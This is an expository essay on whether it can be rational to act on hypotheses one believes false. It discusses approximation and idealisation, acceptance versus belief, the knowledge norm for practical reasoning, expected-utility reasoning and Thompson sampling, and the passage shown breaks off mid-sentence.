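# Whether It Can Be Rational to Act on a Hypothesis One Believes False or Inconsistent

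## What it means to act on a hypothesis one rejects

Surveyors and builders know that the Earth is round, but they successfully use town plans that treat the ground as flat. They are relying on a hypothesis they believe to be false. Engineers do the same when they work out trajectories with Isaac Newton's laws of motion, which relativity theory has superseded, and so do economists when they predict prices by assuming that every buyer calculates perfectly. Philosophers, statisticians and scientists disagree about when such reliance is rational, and why. A hypothesis here is a claim about how things are, which may be true or false. A model is a simplified description, a set of equations or a computer program used to predict or plan. To rely on a hypothesis is to use it as a premise, or to calculate with a model that contains it, when deciding what to do.

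We can calculate the flat map's error exactly. On a sphere of radius R, a circle whose radius r is measured along the surface has a circumference of 2πR sin(r/R), which is smaller than the 2πr it would have on a plane. Einstein, in *Special and General Relativity*, imagined flat creatures living on such a surface. They could discover the radius of their world without leaving it by comparing the circumferences of circles with their diameters, but if they could reach only a very small region, they could not tell it from a plane.

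The Earth's mean radius is about 6,371 km, so the flat-earth formula for circumference, 2πr, overstates the length of a fence around a circular reserve 10 km in radius by about 2.6 cm in nearly 63 km. At a radius of 100 km the error is 26 metres, and at 1,000 km it is about 26 km. At 10,000 km the formula gives about 62,800 km, when the true figure is about 40,000 km. If that last circle is centred on the North Pole, it runs almost along the equator. Norton points out in *Non-Euclidean Geometry and Curved Spaces* that the equator is only four times as long as its distance from the pole. Isaac Asimov (1989) described the flat-earth theory as wrong but "nearly right". The theory is accurate enough for building the fence but useless for planning airline routes, although it is equally false in both cases.

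### Belief, credence and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true in every context and in response to evidence. As Soter remarks in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a person who believed that Mercury is the planet nearest the sun on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays would be very odd. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, reports a common view that fully believing a claim consists partly in being disposed to rely on it, by reasoning from it, asserting it and taking it for granted in one's plans. Belief and reliance normally occur together, so relying on a claim without believing it needs some explanation.

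Credence is confidence in a claim, measured from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the last train has not yet left may still treat the question as open and check the timetable, whereas someone who fully believes it would just walk to the station. Fogal notes that exact numbers are at best an idealisation of anyone's state of mind. So people can use the usual theory of rational choice, which relies on such numbers, without believing every part of it.

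According to that theory a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act A, list the states s that the world might be in, multiply the agent's credence in each state by the value to her of doing A in that state, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A, s)

Here P(s) is the agent's credence in state s, and U(A, s) is the value of act A in that state. (This simple form assumes that the act does not affect which state obtains.) Suppose a householder has a credence of 0.002 that her house, worth $300,000, will burn down this year, and an insurer offers full cover for $400. If dollars can stand in for utility, going without cover has an expected utility of 0.002 × (−300,000) = −600, while buying cover costs her 400 whatever happens, so she should buy it. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, call this a "standard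 picture" of rational action. On this picture, what an agent should do depends only on her utilities and credences, so she does not need to know anything.

Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise in some context, whether or not one believes it. The idea of a policy comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whom Soter quotes. Her own example is a lawyer who thinks on the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while arguing his case. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, stressed that what a person reasonably accepts can change with the practical pressures on her. Gao (2016), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adapts one of his cases, in which a visitor to Rome in June, without a forecast, assumes the day will stay dry to make planning easier and leaves the umbrella at the hotel. She would drop the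 assumption at once if someone offered her a bet on the weather.

Gao finds three differences between acceptance and belief in the literature. Belief is assessed by evidence, and acceptance by practical standards such as usefulness. A belief holds across contexts, but a person may accept a claim in only some of them. And people can normally accept a claim at will, which they cannot do with belief. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, use "acceptance" differently, to mean regarding a claim as true in any way, so that believing, assuming and imagining are all kinds of acceptance. In this usage, people accept everything they believe, and "mere acceptance" has to mean acceptance of a kind other than belief.

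### Approximation and idealisation

An approximation is an inexact description whose results lie close to the true ones. An idealisation is a deliberate false assumption, such as a frictionless plane, that someone makes to simplify a model. The two often come as a pair, and Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, shows how with a body of unit mass falling from rest through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a friction coefficient, the speed after time t is

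v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, and for small k, the leading term gt accounts for nearly all of the velocity. Writing v = gt for the real body is an approximation. Norton uses "idealisation" for a different, imaginary system for which v = gt holds exactly, in this case a body falling in a vacuum. Many writers instead apply the word to the false assumption that describes the system. If k is 0.1 per second, the formula is about 5 per cent too high after one second. After ten seconds it gives 98 metres per second for a body moving at 62.

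The flat map has the same structure. The true circumference is 2πr − πr³/(3R²) + …, so the flat formula is the leading term, and it is exact for an imaginary system, the plane. The next term is proportional to r³, which is why the error grew roughly a thousandfold when the circle was ten times larger.

Some approximations, though, are not exactly true of any system, even an imaginary one. Norton's example is a colony of bacteria that grows exponentially. The law is inexact because bacteria come in whole numbers and the exponential curve is continuous, but the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. Even so, the law would not be exactly true of an infinite colony, because it would then only equate infinity with infinity. Norton also sets no limit on the error an approximation may have, since 10 per cent may be excellent in one setting and dreadful in another.

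### Three senses of acting on a hypothesis

Suppose someone disbelieves a hypothesis H. "She acted on H" might mean that she chose the act that would be best if H were true, that she used H as a premise in deciding what to do, or that she calculated with a model that contains H. A person can do one of these without doing another, and arguments about whether it can be rational to act on a falsehood go wrong quickly when people confuse them.

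A householder who buys fire insurance chooses the act that would be best if her house were going to burn down. She believes it will not, but a credence of 0.002 that it will and a large possible loss are enough to justify the purchase. She does not use "my house will burn down" as a premise. If she did, she would also move the furniture out and sleep somewhere else. Sometimes the same act is best whether a hypothesis H is true or false. For example, a contractor fencing a 10 km reserve should order the same amount of wire whether the Earth is flat or round. Hardly anyone disputes that a person who disbelieves H can rationally choose the act that would be best if H were true. The dispute is about whether she can rationally use H as a premise or a model.

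The contractor might reason that the ground is flat, so the perimeter is 2πr and she needs 62.83 km of wire. Or she might reason that the flat-ground formula is accurate to within 3 cm at this radius, so she needs 62.83 km of wire. She orders the same amount either way, but only the first line of reasoning has a false premise. In Gao's main example, a scientist called Mary, short of time, computes the fuel for a trip to the moon directly from Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, although she could have reasoned from the true premise that the law is accurate enough for her purpose. Defenders and critics of acceptance argue about whether people in her position really do reason from the false premise, and whether they may.

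Epistemologists have a related notion of acting as if a claim were true. Fantl and McGrath, in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, treat relying on a claim as the basic idea, and "practical adequacy" as only one semi-technical way to spell it out. Roughly, a claim is practically adequate for someone when her actual evidence favours the same act she would choose if she were certain of the claim. Their caution seems right, since the contractor's order would be the same on either view of the Earth's shape, and we cannot tell from it which premise she used.

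Someone can calculate with a model without ever stating its false assumption to herself. In *Derivation and definition of a linear aircraft model*, a NASA reference publication, Duke derives equations for a rigid aircraft of constant mass flying over a flat, nonrotating earth. An engineer can put a flight condition into those equations without thinking about the shape of the Earth, and if somebody else built the model, she may not know that it assumes H. Her own premise is a claim about how the aircraft will respond, which she takes from the output and which may well be true or very close to it.

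### How a hypothesis can fail

Some rejected hypotheses are only probably false. A doctor who has a credence of 0.05 that her patient has a rare infection believes the patient does not have it, but she can still account for the possibility in an expected-utility calculation.

People also act on hypotheses they know to be false. Mary's credence in Newton's laws, taken as exact and universal, is zero or close to it, and so is the surveyor's credence in a flat Earth. Weighting these hypotheses by credence would give them almost no influence on the decision, yet Mary uses Newton's laws throughout her calculation. A hypothesis can therefore be useful despite having low credence, and any account of rational reliance has to explain how.

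Other hypotheses are false by design. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, lists the ideal gas, the infinitely large population and *homo economicus*, the perfectly calculating agent of economic theory. People once believed that Newton's laws were literally true, and it took evidence and a better theory to change their minds, but a modeller who stipulates an infinite population never believed in one. Because she chose the falsehood, she is often well placed to say in which direction it will mislead her and by how much. The same sentence can move from one class to the other, as when Duke stipulates that the Earth is flat, which people once asserted as fact.

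Finally, a hypothesis may be inconsistent, meaning that its claims cannot all be true together. Critics have often said this of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Inconsistency is a distinct problem, if only because in ordinary logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction. It also raises doubts about the otherwise unproblematic idea of choosing the act that would be best if H were true, since H is not true in any possible situation.

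### Believing because it pays

Relying on H is different from making oneself believe H because the belief would be useful. Blaise Pascal's wager concerns belief: on Gao's reading, Pascal's God demands that people believe in him, and the reason to go to church is to acquire that belief. William James, in "The Will to Believe" (1896), defended a right to believe without sufficient evidence in certain momentous choices that the evidence cannot settle. Soter gives the standard modern example of an athlete who may run better if she believes, against the odds, that she will win.

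In these examples the benefit comes from being in the state of belief. The surveyor would gain nothing by coming to believe that the Earth is flat, and the belief would mislead her when she planned a long flight. The obstacles also differ, because people cannot simply decide what to believe, as Fogal and most philosophers hold, though they can choose which evidence to look for and how hard to think about it. Pascal's churchgoing is therefore an indirect way of coming to believe. Gao also describes a variant of the wager that does concern reliance. A person without faith calculates that living as if God existed has the higher expected utility, and from then on uses "God exists" as a premise in her plans. To get that result she needs some credence above zero that God exists, but she does not need to believe it.

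### The main answers

Hawthorne and Stanley hold that when a choice depends on a claim, a person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if she knows it. Gao rejects this principle. Drawing on Bratman's earlier work, Gao argues that acceptance can be enough, so a person may reason from a premise she does not believe when the practical demands of the context favour it. In standard decision theory, an agent does not have to use anything uncertain as a premise, because she weights every hypothesis by her credence in it and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Another view is that a model that has predicted well is worth relying on whether or not its assumptions are true. Others think that a false theory succeeds because of its true parts, and that one should rely on those parts.

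## Must a premise be known, or is it enough to accept it?

### The case for requiring knowledge

Suppose someone paid a dollar for a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Before the draw, somebody offers her a cent for it. She reasons that because she will lose, she will get nothing if she keeps the ticket and a cent if she sells it, so she ought to sell. The premise that she will lose is very probably true, and the rest seems to follow. Yet the reasoning is absurd, because the chance of the first prize alone makes the ticket worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley, who use this example in *Knowledge and Action*, think the most natural explanation is that she does not know she will lose.

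They generalise this into the Reason-Knowledge Principle: when a choice depends on a claim p, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p. A choice depends on p when the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. Whether to sell the ticket depends on whether it will lose, but not on who printed it. "Appropriate" means permissible, so people need not use everything they know in every decision. Gao reads "treating p as a reason" as using p as a premise.

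People often criticise decisions in these terms. When a man drops his health insurance because he feels healthy, his mother can object that he doesn't know he won't fall ill. A sous-chef told to take a cake out if it is done looks incompetent if he takes it out without knowing that it is done, even if it is. The principle also makes knowledge sufficient. In Gao's example, someone who knows that her door is locked does nothing wrong by not going back to check. Hawthorne and Stanley consider the harder case of a person who knows she turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving home. They lean towards saying that she shouldn't go back, though they would excuse her if she did.

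The lottery reasoning is bad even when it leads to a good sale. Hawthorne and Stanley illustrate this by changing the price. Someone offers five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two, and the owner sells it on the grounds that it will lose. She is right to sell, but her reason is a bad one. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to reason that the patient will not die. Hawthorne and Stanley used these two cases to argue that a principle of Fantl and McGrath's did not cover the use of premises that people don't know. Fantl and McGrath later defended, in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, the principle that whatever a person knows is warranted enough to justify her in acting.

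Other philosophers think that requiring knowledge is too demanding. Suppose a traveller reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, and it is hard to fault her for running to catch her train. Littlejohn (2009) argued in *Must we act only on what we know?* that a person may treat a claim as a reason without knowing it, although Gao reports that he later defended a knowledge norm. Some of the rival norms Gao lists require justified belief. Mikkel Gerken requires belief with as much warrant as the deliberator's situation calls for, and Ram Neta requires a justified belief that one knows.

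Hawthorne and Stanley reply with the case of Hannah, whose husband goes missing in a war. She waits five years, reasonably assumes that he is dead, and remarries. When he returns from captivity, they say, he might legitimately complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing. This case seems weaker evidence than the lottery case. His complaint is understandable, but it is not obviously about her rationality, since she might have waited the rest of her life without finding out.

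All these alternatives to knowledge still require belief. A surveyor using a flat map does not believe that the ground is flat, so requiring justified belief instead of knowledge would still not allow her to use that premise.

### Acceptance as a policy

Acceptance, as Cohen defined it, does not require belief. It is a policy, so a person can decide to adopt it and can restrict it to one task. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, adds that Cohen tied acceptance to putting something into words, aloud or silently, so that animals and infants can have beliefs but cannot accept anything. Mosterín compares believing to being in love, which people cannot choose, and accepting to getting married, which they can.

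Bratman's argument for acceptance comes from his work on planning. People have limited time and attention and must coordinate with one another and with their later selves. So, as Bratman describes it, they settle part of a plan early and fill in the rest as they go, ruling out options that conflict with what they have settled. Someone who reconsidered every uncertainty at each step would lose most of the benefit of planning. The visitor to Rome does not have to reconsider the weather each time she chooses where to go next.

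Accepting a premise can be reasonable not only because it saves effort, but also because a mistake in one direction would do more harm than a mistake in the other. Mosterín describes an engineer who doesn't know how much traffic a new bridge will carry. To be safe, he accepts an unrealistically high figure when he orders the materials. The project's financial manager is no better informed, but he accepts an unrealistically low figure when he works out whether the tolls will cover the costs. Mosterín points out that one person could do both jobs and accept both figures.

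In another of Mosterín's cases, an academic is invited to contribute to a volume in honour of a colleague. He doubts that the book will ever appear, and he would not contribute if he knew that it never would. But he accepts that it will appear and starts writing. He needs the assumption because his work would be pointless without it, not because it simplifies a forecast or adds a margin of safety.

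Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. A mathematician who assumes that the square root of two is a fraction, to derive a contradiction, risks nothing on its being true. Mosterín counts this as acceptance too, but on Bratman's division it looks like supposition. The engineer, by contrast, buys steel based on the figure he has accepted.

Bratman also thinks a person may reasonably leave some of her beliefs out of what she accepts. Hawthorne and Stanley describe such a case, in which a man knows he is paranoid about dirt. After washing his hands he still believes they are dirty, but he makes himself disregard the belief. They say he is right to do so because he knows the belief is not knowledge. A defender of acceptance would say he has declined to accept what he believes. Both descriptions fit, so the case does not favour either side.

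### Why beliefs should fit together and acceptances need not

One person can accept both traffic figures without being confused because acceptance, unlike belief, can vary with context. If two of her beliefs conflict, at least one of them is false wherever she might use it, and she has reason to look for the mistake. Gao calls this an ideal of agglomeration, meaning that a person should aim to combine all her beliefs into one consistent view. The lottery raises doubts about how far anyone can live up to this ideal. An accepted claim only has to serve the purpose for which she accepts it. She uses the high figure to make the bridge strong and the low one to keep the budget cautious, and neither has to match the actual traffic.

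Within a single calculation, though, accepting conflicting premises can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the planner expects between 12,000 and 40,000 vehicles a day. Each pays a toll of $2 and causes 50 cents of wear, and the loan for a bridge strong enough for 40,000 costs $10,000 a day. At 12,000 vehicles the tolls bring in $24,000 and the wear costs $6,000, so the bridge makes $8,000 a day after the loan payment. At 40,000 it makes $50,000. But if she calculates the tolls from the low figure and the wear from the high one, she gets a loss of $6,000 a day and abandons a bridge that would pay for itself at any level of traffic she thinks possible.

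She made no mistake in ordering steel for 40,000 vehicles and then budgeting for the tolls of 12,000. She must repay the loan whatever the traffic, but she will only have the wear of 40,000 vehicles if that many come and pay. So people who accept conflicting claims for different purposes need to keep track of which results from one calculation they can safely use in the other. Believing a single best estimate would spare them that trouble, but it would give them no margin of safety.

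### Mary's calculation

The bridge planner may have no firm belief about the traffic. Gao's main example, Mary's hurried fuel calculation for a lunar module, is more extreme, because Mary believes that her premise is false. Gao stipulates that she knows the general theory of relativity to be true but has no time to use it. She reasons in three steps:

1. I must calculate the vector sum of the forces on the object (their total, taking direction into account).
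2. The vector sum of the forces on an object equals its mass times its acceleration.
3. Therefore I shall multiply the object's mass by its acceleration.

Step 2 is Newton's second law, which Mary believes is false. She therefore neither knows it nor has a justified belief in it, but Gao thinks nobody would call her reasoning improper. Her conclusion is a decision to act, so she need not end up believing anything false. She can go on to believe that the module needs about so many tonnes of fuel, which may well be true.

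Gao concludes that neither knowledge nor belief is necessary for properly using a claim as a premise, and she argues that neither is sufficient. Suppose Mary has twenty seconds to enter a rough estimate into a machine. She knows the relativistic law, but it would be unreasonable for her to start calculating from it. Gao adds the case of Karen, who knows the axioms of number theory and urgently needs to know whether a claim is a theorem. Meera, who is reliable about mathematics, has told her that it is. Karen should rely on Meera's word rather than start deriving the answer from the axioms, even though Meera happens to be wrong.

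The argument against sufficiency is the weaker of the two. It would be unreasonable for Mary to spend time on a long calculation, but it would be equally unreasonable if her evidence for relativity were perfect. A defender of the knowledge norm can say that her knowledge entitles her to the premise and that the twenty-second limit gives her a separate reason not to use it. Gao partly allows for this by aiming the argument only at those who, like Hawthorne and Stanley, understand appropriateness as rational permissibility in general. The time limit is irrelevant to a norm that concerns only whether a premise is good enough epistemically, that is, in its relation to evidence and truth.

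The argument against necessity also has a gap, because the Reason-Knowledge Principle covers only choices that depend on p. Mary's choice does not depend on whether Newton's second law is exactly true. Multiplying mass by acceleration is her best course if the law is true, and also if it is false in the way she thinks, because the error is too small to matter. Likewise, the fencing contractor's order does not depend on whether the Earth is flat. Something similar holds whenever the error in an approximation is too small to change the decision.

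Hawthorne and Stanley say explicitly that their principle does not rule out using p as a reason when the choice does not depend on it. But they built it from a shorter one, the Action-Knowledge Principle, which permits treating p as a reason for acting only if you know that p, whether or not the choice depends on p. Mary does violate the shorter principle. Its defenders could keep only the longer one, but their account would then not cover harmless approximations, which are the most common cases of relying on a falsehood. They would also still have to account for the Rome visitor, the bridge engineer and the academic, whose choices do depend on claims they don't know.

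### Whether the real premise is something known

The main defense of the knowledge norm is that these people have described their own reasoning loosely. Mary's real premise would be that Newton's law, though false, is accurate enough for this calculation, and she knows that.

Hawthorne and Stanley argue similarly about uncertain claims. Suppose a driver reaches a fork and cannot check the route. She thinks her restaurant is more likely to be on the left, and turns left. In their view, she may not treat "the restaurant is on the left" as her reason, but she may use the known claim that it is probably on the left, or the fact that three of the five people she asked pointed that way. On this account, the visitor to Rome relies on the known claim that rain is unlikely enough.

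Behaviour can sometimes show which premise a person is using. Hawthorne and Stanley note that someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while someone who thinks that it will rain cancels the walk. The visitor to Rome might go on to buy an expensive, non-refundable ticket for an open-air concert that evening. If she stops to reconsider the chance of rain, her premise was probably about that chance. If she buys the ticket without reconsidering because she has already settled on a dry day, her premise is simply that it will be dry. People surely do both, so how often they reason from accepted premises is partly a question for psychology.

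Within the range where Newton's laws are accurate, no such test will separate Mary's two possible premises, so Gao needs other arguments. Gao argues that Mary isn't using "force equals mass times acceleration" as shorthand for something longer, because she isn't talking to anyone who could fill in the rest. Gao adds that if a critic objected that the law is false, Mary could properly agree and reply that treating it as true makes things simpler and gives a result accurate enough for her purpose. If she had been speaking loosely, she ought to reply instead that she had meant something else.

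The exchange with the critic is less decisive than Gao suggests, since Mary mentions the known claim in her own defence. A better reason for doubting the paraphrase is that it changes the calculation. Mary can go straight from "force equals mass times acceleration" to the next line. If she starts instead from "mass times acceleration is within a tenth of a per cent of the force", she can only derive a result with an error attached, and she has to carry that error through every later line. If each of twenty multiplications can be a tenth of a per cent too high, the answer can be about 2 per cent too high. So even if she knows that each step is accurate enough by itself, the fuel estimate may not be. Reasoning from the paraphrase would mean doing an error analysis, and Mary has no time for one. She needs to know that the whole method gives good enough answers to problems of this kind.

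Gao also discusses cases in which the error is not a matter of degree. Some philosophers of mathematics think that numbers do not exist and that arithmetic is a useful fiction. If one of them adds seven and five to work out how many chairs to set out, she uses "7 + 5 = 12" as a premise while believing that it is literally false. Her known premise would have to be something like "according to arithmetic, seven and five make twelve", together with a claim that arithmetic is reliable for counting chairs, because "accurate enough" is not a natural paraphrase here. Gao's case of another sceptic is less persuasive. An argument convinces this sceptic that she doesn't know she has a cup of coffee in her hand, so she suspends judgement, but she still drinks the coffee. Gao concedes that the sceptic's mind may be divided, with her old belief still guiding what she does, and so draws only a conditional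 conclusion from the case.

Even if the known claim is not a step in Mary's reasoning, it might still justify that reasoning. Gao accepts that Mary's belief in the law's accuracy makes it reasonable for her to adopt the premise, but calls this role indirect. Gao says that the knowledge norm is about premises and that Mary's premise is the false law.

An accountant who rounds every entry to the nearest thousand dollars writes 48,000 for 48,213, so nearly every line of her working is false. She does not repeat at each line that the rounding is harmless. But if she had no reason to think it harmless, she could not rely on her total, however carefully she added. Likewise, if Mary had no grounds for trusting Newton's laws at the speeds of a lunar module, her three steps would be the same, but she would not be entitled to the result. The claim about accuracy therefore justifies her reliance, although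 she does not reason from it. Gao is right about the structure of her reasoning, and the defenders of the knowledge norm are right that a false premise needs support from something true.

This leaves room for a revised norm, on which a person may rely on p only if she knows p or knows that relying on p is good enough for the task. Gao could accept at least part of this norm, having said that the argument is compatible with epistemic norms that apply only to some premises. But the revised norm revives the earlier dispute. Suppose Mary believes Newton's laws are accurate enough for this trip because of a handbook that is right only through a lucky misprint. Her belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, so she is in the same position as the traveller with the stopped clock. We can't settle from Mary's original case whether justified true belief is enough, because Gao never puts Mary's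 belief about accuracy in doubt.

### Whether Mary needs an excuse

Defenders of the knowledge norm could instead hold that Mary breaks it but has a good excuse. Hawthorne and Stanley say this about someone who grabs an umbrella on her way out without having had time to learn how likely rain is. They compare her to a man who has inconsistent beliefs when an axe-murderer attacks him. Nobody would expect him to sort out his beliefs before defending himself, but the inconsistency is still a failure of rationality. In their view, the fact that we don't blame people who have to decide quickly is not evidence against the norm.

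McGlynn (2007) was uneasy about this style of defence before their argument appeared in print. McGlynn complained that philosophers had defended a related norm, that people should assert only what they know, by excusing the violator in almost every apparent counterexample. Gao objects that scientists who use Newton's laws for good reasons don't seem to have done anything that needs excusing. Following Gerken, Gao also argues that appeals to excuses are ad hoc unless someone explains what counts as an excuse.

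Mary's case is easier for Hawthorne and Stanley to explain because she is in a hurry, and urgency is a familiar excuse. But engineers who have all week still use Newton's laws, since the extra accuracy of relativity would not change anything they build. Gao notes that teachers use the laws too. An excuse normally covers something a person should have done differently if circumstances had allowed, and here more time would make no difference. Universities also teach this kind of reasoning and examine students on it, which would be strange if it were a lapse.

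The excuse is more plausible for the woman with the umbrella, because with another minute she could have checked a forecast and been better placed to decide. So appealing to excuses may work in some urgent cases but still fail for the ordinary use of approximations.

### What limits acceptance

If people can accept claims at will and for practical reasons, they might seem free to accept whatever is convenient. Mosterín's list of reasons includes some unattractive ones, such as advancing one's career. Hawthorne and Stanley give examples where the danger is more serious. A doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is safe, and a parent lets a child play near a dog without knowing whether it bites. Both seem negligent, even if no harm follows. It would have been convenient for the doctor to accept that the needle was safe, because that would have saved checking it.

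Gao answers that we can criticize an acceptance on practical grounds as well as support it. An engineer who used Newton's laws to design a particle collider would be open to criticism, because the laws are not precise enough for that purpose. Accepting them would not make her action rational, however much work it saved. The same practical standards count against the doctor, since saving a minute matters very little compared with the risk of infecting a patient.

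In these cases, it matters how much would go wrong if the accepted claim were false. Mary has good grounds for thinking that the error is small. The visitor to Rome has no such grounds, because the day might be thoroughly wet, but then she would only get soaked. The bridge engineer's figure may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but he knows that it is wrong in the safe direction. The doctor has no comparable grounds for thinking that an error about the needle would do little harm. A person can choose what to accept, but to accept a claim reasonably she needs some grounds for judging how much harm an error would be likely to do to her or to others, and wanting the claim to be harmless doesn't provide them.

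A planner who accepts a claim also has to use it consistently. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, argues that consciously accepting a claim creates a commitment that constrains how one ought to treat the claim afterwards. If the planner has accepted the low traffic figure for the bridge's budget, she should not switch to the high one when the tolls look disappointing. She may change the figure if she learns something new about the traffic or finds the low figure too cautious for its purpose, but then she should redo the whole budget.

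Purely practical standards for accepting a premise seem least adequate when one person benefits from the acceptance and another is harmed by it. A researcher who accepts a fashionable hypothesis because it will win her a grant may be serving her own interests well. But if she then recommends a treatment based on that hypothesis, her patients could reasonably ask for evidence, which the grant does not provide.

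In her doctoral thesis, *Belief, Knowledge and Action* (2016), Gao grants that people usually treat knowledge as what entitles someone to use a premise, and she explains this by how belief responds to practical matters. But the habit also makes sense among people who rely on each other's decisions. It is usually easier for a patient to ask whether her doctor knew the needle was safe than to check the doctor's estimate of how harmful a mistake would be.

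## Weighing every hypothesis by its probability

A person who weighs every hypothesis by her credence in it doesn't have to settle on a premise. The doctor with a credence of 0.05 that her patient has a rare infection doesn't have to accept, even for practical purposes, that he has it or that he doesn't. She can compare how each treatment would turn out in both cases.

### Treating a disease the patient probably does not have

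Suppose that treatment always works but does 1 unit of harm, while the untreated disease does 100. Let p be the doctor's credence that the patient has the disease. Treating him does 1 unit of harm whether or not he has it, and not treating him does 100p units of expected harm. So she should treat him whenever p is more than 0.01. At 0.05, not treating him has five times the expected harm of treating him. She should therefore treat every patient for whom her credence is 0.05, even though only about one in twenty of them has the disease if her credences are accurate.

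More generally, if treatment carries a loss of C and the untreated disease a loss of L, the threshold is C/L. This rule specifies how safe a needle must be before a doctor may use it without checking, which acceptance left vague. If checking carries a loss of 1 and an infection a loss of 10,000, she should check unless her credence that the needle is contaminated is below one in ten thousand.

Sometimes the best act is not the best one on any of the hypotheses. Suppose the patient certainly has one of two infections, which are equally likely. Each has its own drug, which cures it at no cost but does harm of 100 to someone with the other infection. A third drug cures both at a cost of 10. Either specific drug has an expected cost of 50, so the doctor should prescribe the third. But if she took either infection as a premise, she would prescribe a specific drug. (All of this assumes that her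 credences obey the laws of probability, since otherwise she might accept a set of bets that is sure to lose.)

### When a single estimate is enough

It is much easier to plan around one estimate than around a whole range of possibilities, and sometimes nothing is lost by doing so. Suppose a forecaster has to name a number a, and her loss is the square of her error. If the true quantity X has mean μ and variance σ² by her credences, her expected loss is

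E[(a − X)²] = (a − μ)² + σ²

She can't change σ², so she should name the mean, just as she would if she were certain that X equals μ. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) extended it to plans over many periods. If a firm's costs are quadratic and its circumstances respond linearly to its decisions, it can make its first decision as if future sales were certain to equal their expected values, then recalculate as it learns more.

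A forecaster's best estimate can even be one she is sure is wrong. Suppose she thinks a river will crest at either 2 metres or 6 metres, with equal probability. If she names 4 metres, her squared error is 4 in either case. If she names 2 metres, it is 0 or 16, which averages 8. So she should name 4 metres, although she gives that height no credence.

With other losses, treating an estimate as exact can be expensive. A seller buys goods at 2 each, sells them at 10 and cannot resell what is left over. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. If she orders q units, she will sell q − q²/400 of them on average, so her average profit is

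10(q − q²/400) − 2q = 8q − q²/40

If demand were certain to be 100, she would order 100 and make 800. But when demand varies, ordering 100 makes only 550 on average, while ordering 160 makes 640. Each missed sale costs her 8 and each leftover costs 2, so she should keep adding units as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 2/10. That chance falls to 2/10 at 160. She orders 160 even though she is 80 per cent confident that demand will be lower.

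Mosterín's bridge engineer did something similar when he accepted a high traffic figure to be safe, but he had no rule for how high it should be. The seller can calculate how large a margin to add. If her goods cost 5 each instead of 2, a missed sale and a leftover would each cost her 5, and the best order would be 100 again. She could then treat demand as exactly 100 at no cost, although she would be just as uncertain about it as before.

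### Acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

When someone makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, each act can also teach her something. A hospital choosing between two treatments for each new patient wants to cure that patient, but it also wants to find out which treatment is better. In principle it could work out the value of everything it might learn and include that in the expected utility of each choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how computer programs learn by trial and error, describes this fully Bayesian approach as computationally intractable. A common approximation is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) sets it out as a loop:

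1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis's chance equal to your current credence in it.
2. Choose the act that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result.
4. Update your credences and return to step 1.

An agent with a credence of 0.2 that treatment B is better than treatment A will therefore try B a fifth of the time. Suppose the agent began by regarding every cure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each treatment, has never tried A, and has tried B three times and seen it fail each time. Its credence that B is better is then 0.2. If it tries B again, that credence rises to one third if B works and drops to one sixth if B fails.

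For a single choice this would be a poor method. If the agent scored 1 for picking the better treatment and 0 otherwise, always picking A would score 0.8 on average, while picking B a fifth of the time would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Trying B makes sense only if the agent can use the result in later choices. An agent that always chose the treatment with the better record so far might abandon the better treatment for good after a few unlucky failures.

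Thompson sampling therefore gives an agent a reason to act, for one round, as if a hypothesis it disbelieves were true. As with Bratman's acceptance, the agent uses the hypothesis only in a limited context and drops it afterwards. But the agent picks the hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, rather than for convenience.

Researchers measure the method's losses as regret, the expected reward from always choosing the best option minus the reward the agent actually gets. According to *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018), researchers long ignored the method because it had no theoretical guarantees, until Kaufmann and colleagues proved in 2012 that it is optimal for yes-or-no rewards. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the expected regret over T rounds with K options is at most a constant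 times √(KT ln T). If T grows from ten thousand to a million, this bound grows only about twelvefold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about an eighth.

The losses grow even more slowly when one option is clearly better than the rest. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) bounds the expected number of times an agent tries a worse option when it can only sample approximately from its credences. The bound grows with the logarithm of T and with the inverse square of the gap between that option and the best one, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the bound.

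Such guarantees assume that the distribution of each option's rewards stays the same. The method can still work despite some mismatch between its model and the world. For example, rewards might fall anywhere between 0 and 1 while the agent's model allows only successes and failures. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* handles this by having the agent toss a coin whose chance of heads equals the reward, then record heads as a success and tails as a failure. But if a treatment gradually stops working because bacteria become resistant to it, none of the agent's hypotheses about a fixed cure rate is true.

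### Probabilities for models known to be false

The main objection to weighing hypotheses by their probability concerns cases like that, in which the agent knows that every hypothesis on the list is false. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, discusses a formula for a storm's maximum wind speed Y, given its minimum air pressure X:

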